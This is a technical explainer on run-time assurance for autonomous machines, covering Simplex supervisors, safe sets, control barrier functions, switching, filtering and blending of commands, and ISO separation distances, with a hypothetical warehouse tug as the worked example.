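# Combining supervisors, safety zones, arbitration and confidence estimators in autonomous control systems

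## The parts of the system and the example used throughout

An autonomous control system measures its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out, many times a second, without a person approving each step. Driverless cars, drones, industrial robots and parts of power and chemical plants work this way. A growing number of these systems include a neural network or another program that engineers trained on data instead of writing its rules by hand. The AI component is the learned or otherwise unverified part that proposes what the machine should do next. Because nobody can yet show that such a part will behave safely in every situation, engineers add protective mechanisms that can limit or replace its proposals. Different teams often build these mechanisms, and mechanisms that work individually can still fail when combined.

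### Why engineers guard the AI component instead of proving it safe

Testing cannot supply the evidence that regulators ask for. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial by Air Force and university researchers, starts from the commercial aviation standard, which counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), which examines a hypothetical flight test of a neural network controller, cites an estimate that an autonomous controller would need hundreds of billions of test hours. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would take more than eleven thousand years to log one hundred billion hours.

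Researchers have mathematically proved properties of some neural network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity and changing nature of these systems often rule out rigorous guarantees. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, go further and treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition. They note that a network can fail on inputs unlike its training data, and that a small malicious change to an image can make it give a wrong answer with a very high confidence score. They add that graphics processors shorten the average response time, but the delay varies greatly between computations, and a correct steering command may be useless if it arrives late.

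Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains this with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast program finishes, the wrapper checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and the same would hold if a person did the fast sorting by hand.

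Control is harder because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha proposes checking the command's consequence instead. If a simple, trusted controller could still keep the machine stable from the resulting state, the command goes through, even if it is incorrect. If that is in doubt, the trusted controller takes over.

With this arrangement, the work of verifying the protective part does not grow as the AI component becomes more complicated, and engineers need not repeat it each time they retrain the network. But the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and it no longer holds if the real machine differs too much from the model. Hobbs and colleagues also note that the approach adds hardware and software that can fail, requires more evidence for certification, and gives attackers more openings. They advise against it wherever a simple controller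 could meet the requirements, and they do not consider it a substitute for having some confidence in the AI component itself.

### Where the pattern came from

The design began as a way to try out new software on running machinery. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated controllers because changing them was too risky. In one anecdote, a research department improved a process in a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install the improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The standard safeguard, running copies of the same software on several computers and taking the majority output, made upgrades even harder. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the rest outvoted them however good the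 new code was, and if they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new code made the whole system fail.

Their solution, the Simplex architecture, pairs two controllers that need to have only the safety requirements in common. New code runs in an "application unit" and can reach the outside world only through a trusted "safety unit", which can hold the plant in a safe operating state if the new code malfunctions. The scheme divides the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (those with damage or injury) and hazardous states, which lie between the two and form the safety margin. To demonstrate it, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the controller while it ran, adding any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues, who developed the system, report that control could improve but not degrade, though the apparatus was small and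 they give no failure counts. The Boeing 777 is a larger example. Sha writes that its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747.

In aviation, the idea became a general method called run-time assurance, which keeps a system safe by checking and correcting an unverified controller while it operates. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* (2024), from the Abu Dhabi research institute TII, credits the term to Lee and co-workers in 1999. Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a project with US Air Force funding, started from Simplex and replaced its single recovery action with several possible ones. Another line of work came from fighter aircraft. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*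 traces that work back to automatic ground collision avoidance, in which the unverified controller is the pilot and the system pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit terrain.

The standards organisation ASTM then published guidance for certifying unmanned aircraft, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017). Its later *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is not limited to unmanned aircraft and presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) classifies Simplex as one instance of run-time assurance.

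The 1995 design allowed engineers to relax the checks as a new component proved reliable. They may never be able to do so with a learned component. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety. The case for the machine's safety then depends on this protection for as long as the machine runs.

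### A driverless warehouse tug

The worked example is a hypothetical driverless tug that tows carts of goods through a warehouse where people also walk. A learned planner proposes its speed and steering. The tug's numbers are below.

| Quantity | Value | What it comes to at top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 4 m/s | 14.4 km/h, an unhurried cyclist's pace |
| Guaranteed braking | 2 m/s² | 2 s and 4 m to a standstill, once the brakes are fully on |
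| Time from sensing to full braking, one supervisor cycle included | 0.3 s | 1.2 m of travel before full braking |
| Position error | up to 0.2 m | an obstacle may be 0.2 m nearer than the tug computes |
| Decisions | 10 per second | 0.4 m of travel from one decision to the next |

"Guaranteed" is meant strictly: the brakes may do better than 2 m/s² but never worse, so long as the conditions behind the guarantee hold.

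Machines of this kind exist as research prototypes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller built for a delivery robot that follows a path along a sidewalk about 2 m wide at no more than 1 m/s. A learned controller drives, and a conventional path-following controller takes over when the robot is about to leave the region in which that takeover is safe. The team tested the system mainly in simulation, with preliminary trials in the field.

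### Four mechanisms and their place in the loop

Four mechanisms work alongside the tug's planner. The supervisor receives the tug's current state and the planner's proposed action, and outputs either that action or the fallback's command. The fallback is a simpler, verified controller or manoeuvre, which for the tug is braking to a standstill. The map of safety zones uses the tug's position and speed to determine which rule applies, such as a lower speed limit in an aisle where people pick goods. The confidence estimator uses sensor data, and often the planner's output or internal signals, to estimate how likely the planner is to be right in the current situation. Arbitration receives all the commands that these mechanisms request in the same cycle and selects the one that the tug executes.

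Depending on the paper, the AI component is called the primary, advanced, complex or high-performance controller, and the fallback is called the backup, recovery, reversionary or high-assurance controller. Diagrams often split the supervisor into a monitor that detects danger and decision logic that picks the command. In a machine with one supervisor and one fallback, that decision logic does all the arbitration. Arbitration becomes a separate design problem when several protections can trigger different actions at once.

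Each cycle of the tug lasts a tenth of a second. A laser scanner and wheel sensors provide readings, which localisation software turns into the state, *x* (position, heading and speed). The planner receives the state and the scan and returns its proposal, which Hobbs and colleagues write as *u*<sub>des</sub>, the desired input. The proposal might be to hold 4 m/s towards a crossing of two aisles. In the same cycle, the fallback computes its own command, full braking, so that the supervisor can use it if necessary. The confidence estimator scores the situation, perhaps low because shrink-wrapped pallets are scattering the laser light. The zone map returns the speed limit for the crossing.

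The supervisor then calculates where the tug would be if it carried out the proposal, up to 0.4 m further on, and checks whether the fallback could still keep every limit from there. It has to look ahead because a violation can become unavoidable before any limit is broken. For example, a tug moving at 4 m/s towards a storage rack one metre away has not yet broken a limit, so its state is in the constraint set, which contains all the states in which no safety limit is being broken now. But the tug needs more than five metres to stop, so its state is outside the safe set, which contains the states in the constraint set from which the limits can still be kept for all future time. Engineers compute the safe set when they draw the zones.

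Arbitration produces one command, *u*<sub>act</sub>, which the motors and brakes execute. In Hobbs and colleagues' formulation, the protective mechanism is a function from the pair (*x*, *u*<sub>des</sub>) to *u*<sub>act</sub>. It must first keep the state within the limits and, subject to that, stay as close as possible to what the AI component proposed. Some supervisors do this by switching controllers, while others, called safety filters, change the proposed action as little as safety allows. New readings arrive a tenth of a second later, and the cycle repeats.

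The confidence estimator judges how reliable the planner is. If the safe set is right, the guarantee holds for any proposal, so this estimate adds nothing to it. Designers want the estimator because the state rarely captures every danger. Nesti and colleagues point out that in complex cases it is hard to write equations that include all the unsafe situations a machine may meet. They suggest using measures of the network's uncertainty, or detectors for unfamiliar inputs, as further triggers for the fallback, but they did not build these into their rover and left them for later work.

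Where the parts run also matters. In Nesti and colleagues' design, the neural network and the safety functions share a chip, but a thin layer of software called a hypervisor keeps them apart. The network runs under Linux on one side, while sensing, actuation, the monitor and the fallback run on the other. Sha gives three conditions for such a separation: faults in the unverified part must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must always get its computing time, and it must work correctly through every fault the designers have assumed possible.

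### The problem of combining them

Each mechanism's guarantee depends on assumptions about the other parts. The tug's supervisor correctly predicts where the tug can stop only if the brakes deliver 2 m/s² and respond within 0.3 s, and the zone boundaries are correct only if the position error stays below 0.2 m. Suppose the brake team measured 2 m/s² with light carts, but heavy carts reduce it to 1.5 m/s². The braking distance from full speed then grows from 4 m to 5.3 m and the supervisor intervenes too late, even though every part still passes its own tests. Jäger and colleagues conclude that the decision module must explicitly account for the assumptions behind the fallback's guarantee, including the simplifications in its mathematics, and must switch before the machine leaves the region where they hold. Switching too quickly between two controllers can also make a machine unstable, even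 if each controller is stable alone. Teams that build their parts separately rarely share such assumptions, and writing them down may not be enough, because the teams use different terms. Schierman, in *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, notes that at the level of steering and stabilising, an assumption is naturally a numerical bound on tracking error, while at the level of mission planning it may be a statement in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or eventually happen. Someone then has to work out whether the bound implies the statement.

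## Drawing the safety zones

A safety zone is a region of state space, physical space or both, with its own operating rule. Listing what needs protection in a warehouse, like the racks, the people and the edge of the loading dock, is usually easy, but working out how far from them the rule must begin to apply is harder, because a moving machine needs room to stop. That distance depends on speed, brakes, delays and measurement errors.

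### The constraint set and the safe set

Hobbs and colleagues explain the calculation with a car driving straight at a wall. Engineers call this model a double integrator, because the control input sets the acceleration, and integrating it once gives the speed and twice gives the position. The wall is at position 0, and the car's position *x*<sub>1</sub> is negative in front of it, so a car two metres away has *x*<sub>1</sub> = −2. Its speed towards the wall is *x*<sub>2</sub>. The control *u* is the acceleration in m/s² and lies between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle).

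The constraint set contains every state with −*x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0, which means every state in which the car has not passed the wall, at any speed. To find the safe set, suppose that the car brakes fully. From speed *x*<sub>2</sub> it stops after *x*<sub>2</sub> seconds and covers *x*<sub>2</sub>²/2 metres, and it has −*x*<sub>1</sub> metres available. An approaching car can therefore stop in time if

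−2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>² ≥ 0.

Two metres from the wall, the highest safe speed is 2 m/s, where the left side is 4 − 4 = 0. At 3 m/s it is 4 − 9 = −5, and the car can no longer avoid the wall, like the tug one metre from the rack. A car that is standing still or reversing only needs to be in front of the wall.

The safe set is forward invariant, which means that a state that starts inside it stays inside it. In symbols, with *C*<sub>S</sub> for the safe set,

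*x*(*t*<sub>0</sub>) ∈ *C*<sub>S</sub> ⟹ *x*(*t*) ∈ *C*<sub>S</sub> for all *t* ≥ *t*<sub>0</sub>.

The safe set lies within the constraint set, so a machine that never leaves the safe set never breaks a limit. A machine inside the constraint set may be unable to stay there, like the car doing 3 m/s, which is inside now but will have to leave.

Nagumo's theorem lets engineers test whether a set with a smooth boundary is invariant by checking only the points on that boundary. For the car, the boundary is *h* = 0, where *h* = −2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>², and *h* changes at the rate −2*x*<sub>2</sub>(1 + *u*). Under full braking (*u* = −1) this rate is zero, and the car follows the boundary until it stops at the wall. Under any gentler command, *h* falls below zero and the car leaves the safe set. The supervisor must therefore command full braking by the time the car reaches the boundary.

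A safe set also depends on the controller meant to keep the machine inside it. If the car's fallback used only half the braking force, the car would need *x*<sub>2</sub>² metres to stop, twice the distance under full braking, and the safe set would shrink. The viability kernel is the largest set that any permitted control can keep invariant, and in this example full braking achieves it. A zone map should therefore identify the fallback used to draw it.

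### The tug's stopping distance

With its braking delay and position error included, the tug needs the following distance in metres to stop before an obstacle that stands still:

*d*(*v*) = 0.3·*v* + *v*²/(2·2) + 0.2,

where *v* is its speed in m/s.

| Speed | Travel before full braking | Braking | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.25 m | 0.2 m | 0.75 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 0.2 m | 1.8 m |
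| 3 m/s | 0.9 m | 2.25 m | 0.2 m | 3.35 m |
| 4 m/s | 1.2 m | 4.0 m | 0.2 m | 5.4 m |

The 0.3 s delay already includes one supervisor cycle, so the formula covers an obstacle that appears just after a decision, and an extra 0.4 m is unnecessary. But *v* must be the highest speed the tug can reach before the brakes act. If the planner may still accelerate the tug during the 0.3 s, a tug measured at 2 m/s needs more than 1.8 m.

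Leaving a term out of the stopping distance has a larger effect than the term's length suggests. A tug that brakes at 2 m/s² and is *s* metres short of its stopping distance hits the obstacle at 2√*s* m/s. If a team forgets the position error, the shortfall can be 0.2 m and the tug hits at 0.9 m/s. If it forgets the delay, the shortfall at top speed is 1.2 m and the tug hits at 2.2 m/s. Without the braking term, it hits at its full 4 m/s. Small shortfalls matter because a braking machine loses most of its speed near the end. Halfway through its braking distance, the tug is still moving at 2.8 m/s.

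Solving the formula for speed gives a highest safe speed of √(4*d* − 0.44) − 0.6 m/s when the tug has *d* metres of clear view. At a crossing where racks restrict the view to 3 m, this is 2.8 m/s, which the zone map can store as the speed limit there. This limit keeps the tug from hitting a pallet left in the aisle, but allowing for a person walking towards the tug takes a longer calculation.

### Computing the boundary beforehand or at run time

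The tug's formula is an explicit boundary. Engineers work it out before the machine runs, and the supervisor only inserts the current speed and distance. Few machines allow such a short formula, so engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy that keeps falling while the fallback is in control. Because it can only fall, the states below any given level form an invariant set. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a weight on a damped spring whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. The resulting set is a safe ellipse inside the square of allowed states, but it leaves out many states in the corners and along the edges from which the weight would also have stayed within the limits.

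Finding the largest safe set generally means solving a partial differential equation over all the machine's states. The computation grows so quickly with the number of state variables that Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, consider it impractical for high-dimensional systems. They instead use an implicit boundary, without writing it down in advance. The supervisor simulates the fallback from a given state and accepts the state if the simulated path stays within all limits.

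A simulation has to end somewhere, and the machine must still be safe afterwards. The path therefore has to finish in a backup set, a region that designers have already shown to be invariant under the fallback. With *φ*(*t*; *x*) for the state after *t* seconds of fallback starting from *x*, *T* for the length of the simulation, *C*<sub>A</sub> for the constraint set and *C*<sub>b</sub> for the backup set, the safe set is

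*C*<sub>S</sub> = {*x* : *φ*(*t*; *x*) ∈ *C*<sub>A</sub> for all *t* from 0 to *T*, and *φ*(*T*; *x*) ∈ *C*<sub>b</sub>}.

A ground vehicle's backup set usually consists of being stopped in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so designers use circles that it can fly indefinitely, and for spacecraft they use safe orbits. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such sets may have no volume, so even the slightest disturbance moves the machine out of them. For example, a tug at rest on a ramp stays at rest only while its brake holds.

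Singletary and colleagues tested the method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, using a model with eight state variables. Their fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The system simulated this turn and measured safety by the smallest margin to any limit along the path and at its end. One simulation covered both the altitude limits and the geofence (a line on the map that the aircraft must not cross), whereas separately computed safe sets may not combine. In fourteen test scenarios in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits. The altitude and geofence limits held, and the only violations were small overshoots of the g-force limit.

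The explicit method does most of its computing during design, when engineers also have time to check the result. But any change to the surroundings or the machine may require a new computation. The implicit method needs more computing power on board but handles change better, because the supervisor can use the latest scan and the current weight of the load in the next simulation. For the tug, the simulation is short, covering at most 2.3 s of motion. However, the supervisor checks only separate points along the path. At 4 m/s, points checked at intervals of 0.1 s are up to 0.4 m apart, and a narrow post could fit between them. Designers therefore have to space the points more closely or add a margin.

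Model error affects both methods, and in a simulation it grows with the length of the path. If the tug brakes at 1.9 m/s² instead of 2, it overshoots the predicted stopping point by 0.05 m from 2 m/s and by 0.21 m from 4 m/s. Designers can shorten the simulation by proving a larger backup set beforehand, so that the path reaches it sooner. They can also replace the single simulated path with all the paths possible within stated bounds on braking, slope and load, and require every one to stay within the limits. That restores the guarantee as long as the bounds are right, though the boundary moves further out.

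For a tug that brakes in a straight line, the explicit formula with live distances from the scanner is enough. Simulation becomes worthwhile if the tug brakes while turning, because the carts then swing through an area that a single distance doesn't describe.

### Distances from people

A person can walk into a stationary tug, so no controller can guarantee that the two never touch. The usual, weaker requirement for robots is that the machine must have stopped before contact.

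For a fixed hazard behind a light curtain, ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance at *S* = *K*·*T* + *C*. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives *K* as 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, and *T* as the total time the system needs to stop. *C* allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before the sensor reacts. In millimetres, *C* is 8(*d* − 14), where *d* is the curtain's detection capability, so a curtain with a detection capability of 30 mm needs an extra 128 mm. The paper adds that a walking robot may itself approach the curtain, adding its speed to the person's.

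The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, takes the robot's motion into account. Its protective separation distance, with the terms as *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists them, is

*S*<sub>p</sub> = *v*<sub>h</sub>(*T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>·*T*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>.

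Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, and the robot needs 0.1 s to react and then 0.4 s to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>h</sub>(*T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>s</sub>) | the person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m |
| *v*<sub>r</sub>·*T*<sub>r</sub> | the robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
| *S*<sub>s</sub> | the robot's travel while braking | 0.2 m |
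| *C* | intrusion before the sensor detects the person | 0.2 m |
| *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub> | errors in measuring the person and the robot | 0.1 m |
| *S*<sub>p</sub> | protective separation distance | 1.4 m |

The formula became part of a full standard in February 2025, when ISO (2025) published the second edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers robot applications and robot cells. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that this edition absorbs the 2016 specification and moves the distance formulas to Annex L, which is binding. Designers who followed the older specification now have to meet the same calculation as a requirement. The 2011 edition only listed speed and separation monitoring as one of four ways for robots to work near people, without instructions for doing it.

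More than half of the 1.4 m comes from the person's movement, so the distance depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* uses 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small, which would shorten the distance in the example above to 1.0 m. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the classical method assumes a constant approach speed. Its version predicts the smallest distance during the robot's stopping movement and assumes the person may accelerate at a constant rate. The allowance *C* covers jerkier motion. A person who speeds up by 2 m/s² covers an extra 0.25 m in the half second before the robot stops, more than the 0.2 m allowed in the table.

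A robot that always keeps the distance required at its top speed will stop more often than it needs to. To avoid this, *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) calculates the highest permissible speed from the current distance. With the figures in the table, the robot may move at up to 1.0 m/s at 1.4 m and 0.62 m/s at 1.0 m, and it must stand still below 0.46 m. In practice, a laser scanner often monitors two fields. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes an inner field in which the robot stops and an outer warning field in which its speed rises linearly with distance to the normal value. With fields at 0.46 m and 1.4 m, this rule would give 0.57 m/s at 1.0 m, slightly below the calculated limit, so the simplification is safe and slows the robot only a little.

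According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition extends to mobile platforms that carry a robot arm. The tug has no arm and so appears to fall outside it, but the same reasoning applies. From 4 m/s the tug takes 2.3 s to stop, during which a person walking towards it covers 3.7 m. This raises the required distance from 5.4 m to 9.1 m, before any allowance for intrusion. At 2 m/s the required distance is 3.9 m. In an aisle where people pick goods, the tug will have to drive slowly, however capable its planner is.

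### Errors in practice

Some teams place the trigger at the limit itself, so the safety zone coincides with the constraint set. A tug moving at 4 m/s that begins to react at the edge of a forbidden area travels 5.2 m into it. Slow trials may not reveal the mistake, because at 0.5 m/s the tug overruns the edge by only 0.2 m. The g-force overshoots on the X-62 have a related cause. The team limited the commanded load to between 0.2 and 4 g, since in their model the actual load could never exceed the command. The real actuators behaved less simply than the model, and the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the command limits or computing a proper safe set with a better actuator model.

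Maps go out of date. If someone moves a rack one metre towards the aisle and the tug's map still shows the old position, the tug can hit the rack at 2 m/s even though every calculation is correct. A scanner that detects the rack prevents this, provided that the supervisor uses the shorter of the mapped and scanned distances. Live data can also be stale. At top speed, the tug travels 2 m if a scan arrives half a second late. Hobbs and colleagues describe a separate monitor for failed or outdated sensor signals, which keeps the protective system from acting on them. The tug still needs a rule for what to do without the data, and the obvious one is to stop.

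The braking figure may come from tests on a dry floor. Suppose water near the loading dock halves the guaranteed braking to 1 m/s². The tug then needs 9.4 m to stop from top speed instead of 5.4 m, and with the old boundary it hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s. Using the wet figure everywhere would slow the tug even where the floor is dry. A separate zone around the dock with a 2.9 m/s speed limit keeps the stopping distance within 5.4 m on the wet floor, as long as the water stays in that zone.

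Too much caution also causes problems. Suppose the brake team reports 1.5 m/s² to be careful, the localisation team doubles its error to 0.4 m, and the team that draws the zones adds a fifth to the total. The stopping distance grows from 5.4 m to 8.3 m, although each team's choice was reasonable. It is better for each team to pass on its measured worst case and for one person to add the margin once, where everyone can see it.

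Operators may switch off a system that intervenes too early. During the development of automatic ground collision avoidance for fighter aircraft, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The developers therefore measured what pilots considered too early. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Under the resulting criterion, a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 s before it would be too late. Similar trials with human tug drivers would show whether the tug's zones are too wide.

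A better fallback can also shrink an over-wide zone. On the X-62, the system began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, and the team lists a better backup manoeuvre as one remedy. For robot cells, *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes tracking where people spend their time, deriving speeds and distances for that layout, and comparing the new arrangement with the old one on cost, cycle time and space. Such records can show that a walkway or a robot is in the wrong place, but they can't justify a shorter distance than the formula gives, because people sometimes walk where nobody did during the recording.

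## Building the supervisor and its fallback

Once engineers have computed a safe set, they need a supervisor that keeps the machine inside it. The supervisor can switch between controllers, filter the proposed action, or blend that action with the fallback's command, giving the fallback more weight as the safety margin shrinks.

### Testing the next state

A supervisor that checks only the current state can react one cycle too late. Suppose the car driving at the wall can accelerate at between −1 and 1 m/s² and gets a new command every tenth of a second. It is 2.05 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, so *h* = 4.1 − 4 = 0.1 and the state is safe. The AI component proposes full throttle, and the supervisor allows it because the state is safe. A tenth of a second later, the car is 1.85 m from the wall, moving at 2.1 m/s, and needs 2.2 m to stop. The fallback brakes as hard as it can, but the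 car still hits the wall at about 0.85 m/s.

Testing the predicted state, which Hobbs and colleagues call a probe step, avoids this. In the example, *h* would fall to −0.72, so the supervisor rejects the throttle command while full braking can still prevent the crash. The car stops 5 cm from the wall.

Nesti and colleagues write that guaranteed stability requires this prediction, but they left it out of their pendulum controller. Time and computing resources were limited, their safe region was a conservative estimate, and in their experiments no proposal put the pendulum in a state from which the fallback couldn't recover it. A team that also omits the prediction is relying on a safety margin it hasn't measured.

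Looking one step ahead may not be enough if the check takes a long time. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) addresses safety checks that become outdated between computations. Its method calculates in advance how long a check remains valid, so the run-time scheduler needs no model of the machine, and provides a fallback for when no valid check is left. The tug's 0.3 s delay includes one supervisor cycle. If the supervisor took two cycles, the tug would travel another 0.4 m at top speed before braking and could hit an obstacle at 1.3 m/s.

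### Switching to the fallback

Hobbs and colleagues describe two switching algorithms. The region-based one needs a safe set *C*<sub>S</sub> computed beforehand, a fallback *u*<sub>b</sub> that keeps the machine inside it, and a model *F* that predicts the next state. In each cycle the supervisor does the following:

1. It computes the candidate state *x*<sub>cand</sub> = *F*(*x*, *u*<sub>des</sub>).
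2. If *x*<sub>cand</sub> is in *C*<sub>S</sub>, it outputs *u*<sub>des</sub>.
3. Otherwise it outputs *u*<sub>b</sub>.

A machine that starts in *C*<sub>S</sub> stays there whatever the AI component proposes. The supervisor accepts a proposal only after checking that it leads to a state in *C*<sub>S</sub>, and otherwise uses the fallback, under which *C*<sub>S</sub> is invariant. The guarantee depends on the model being accurate.

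The simulation-based algorithm changes only the test. It simulates the fallback from *x*<sub>cand</sub> to check that state against an implicit boundary. For the tug at top speed, the simulation takes 23 steps of a tenth of a second. To allow for model error, designers can test against a slightly smaller set and keep the rest as a buffer. Hobbs and colleagues add that the fallback should bring the machine back out of the buffer, so that it can recover after a disturbance.

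Switching suits machines with a simple fallback and limited computing power, because it needs no derivatives or optimisation. A fixed manoeuvre is also easy for people to understand. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, and according to Hobbs and colleagues, pilots liked it because the manoeuvre matched their training. Switching also has a longer history in certification, since the first ASTM standard for run-time assurance was based on it and only the second edition allowed for filters. Its main drawback is abruptness. The tug would go from normal driving to full braking within one cycle, which wears the brakes and may shift the load.

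### Filtering the proposed action

A safety filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle. Among the permitted actions *u*, it looks for the one that minimises

‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖²

while satisfying one or more constraints of the form *a*(*x*)·*u* + *b*(*x*) ≥ 0. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. The constraints have this form only if the action enters the machine's equations of motion linearly.

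Designers usually obtain the constraints from a control barrier function. This is a function *h* that is zero or positive exactly in the safe set, and for which some permitted action always satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*),

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set, *h* may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as the machine approaches the boundary, and at the boundary *h* may not fall at all.

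For the car, *h* changes at the rate −2*x*<sub>2</sub>(1 + *u*). With the simple choice *α*(*h*) = *h*, the constraint becomes

*u* ≤ *h*/(2*x*<sub>2</sub>) − 1.

At 2 m/s and 4 m from the wall, *h* is 4 and the limit is 0, so the car may coast but not accelerate. At 3 m it must brake at half strength, and at 2 m at full strength. If the AI component proposes an acceleration below the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Designers use *α* to set how early the filter starts to act. With *α*(*h*) = 4*h*, the filter would allow full throttle until the car was 3 m from the wall, then go from full throttle to full braking between 3 m and 2 m.

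The guarantee depends on two conditions. Any action that satisfies the constraints must keep the machine in a safe set, and such an action must exist in every state of that set. The second condition is easy to violate. If a designer uses the distance to the wall as *h*, its rate of change depends on the car's speed but not its acceleration, so the filter can't enforce the constraint by adjusting the acceleration. A designer who overlooks the brakes' limits may also write a constraint that requires more braking than the car can produce. Separate constraints can also contradict each other, and resolving the conflict requires arbitration.

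A filter with an explicit safe set is the only one of the four algorithms compared by Hobbs and colleagues that can work without a fallback. They still recommend one, in case the program finds no solution or a disturbance pushes the machine out of the safe set. Filtering is a good choice for machines that spend long periods near their limits, such as a robot arm working beside a person, if engineers have a good model and can find a suitable *h*.

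### Blending two commands

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) describes the ordinary Simplex switch as a weighted sum of two commands, in which the weights jump from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. It lets the weights change dynamically to avoid sudden transitions. Guardrails, the system that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62, blends in a similar way and comes with a safety guarantee. Its command is

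*u*<sub>act</sub> = (1 − *λ*)·*u*<sub>des</sub> + *λ*·*u*<sub>b</sub>, with *λ* = e<sup>−*β*·max(0, *h*<sub>I</sub>)</sup>.

Here *h*<sub>I</sub> is the smallest margin along the fallback's simulated path. The weight *λ* is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 at the boundary, where the fallback has full control. A larger *β* makes the fallback take over later and more suddenly.

The table compares the three designs for the car at 2 m/s when the AI component keeps commanding full throttle. Commands range from 1 (full throttle) to −1 (full braking).

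| Distance to the wall | Switching | Filtering, *α*(*h*) = *h* | Blending, *β* = 1 per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 4 m | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 m | 1 | −0.5 | 0.26 |
| 2.2 m | −1 | −0.9 | −0.64 |
| 2 m | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Singletary and colleagues prove that the safe set stays invariant under this rule if the fallback keeps the backup set invariant and the functions involved are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their output changes at most in proportion to the change in state. The AI component must also be Lipschitz continuous, whereas a switching supervisor works with any proposal. A planner that jumps between passing a pallet on the left and passing it on the right would violate this continuity condition.

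The proof also assumes that the command changes continuously, but a computer holds each command for a full cycle. With *β* = 10 and the car 2.1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, the blended command is still a mild acceleration. If the computer holds that command for a tenth of a second, the car then needs 15 cm more to stop than it has left. Designers therefore have to match *β* to the cycle time or add a margin.

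Mixing two sensible commands can produce a poor one. If the planner steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, the machine heads straight at the post when the two are weighted equally, and continues to do so until the fallback gains more weight. The tug doesn't have this problem as long as its fallback only brakes.

Singletary and colleagues chose blending, which needs only the margin, because it takes less computation than filtering with a simulated boundary. Such a filter must also calculate how the end of the simulated path depends on each variable in the starting state. Their aircraft model has eight state variables, so this adds 64 equations to the simulation.

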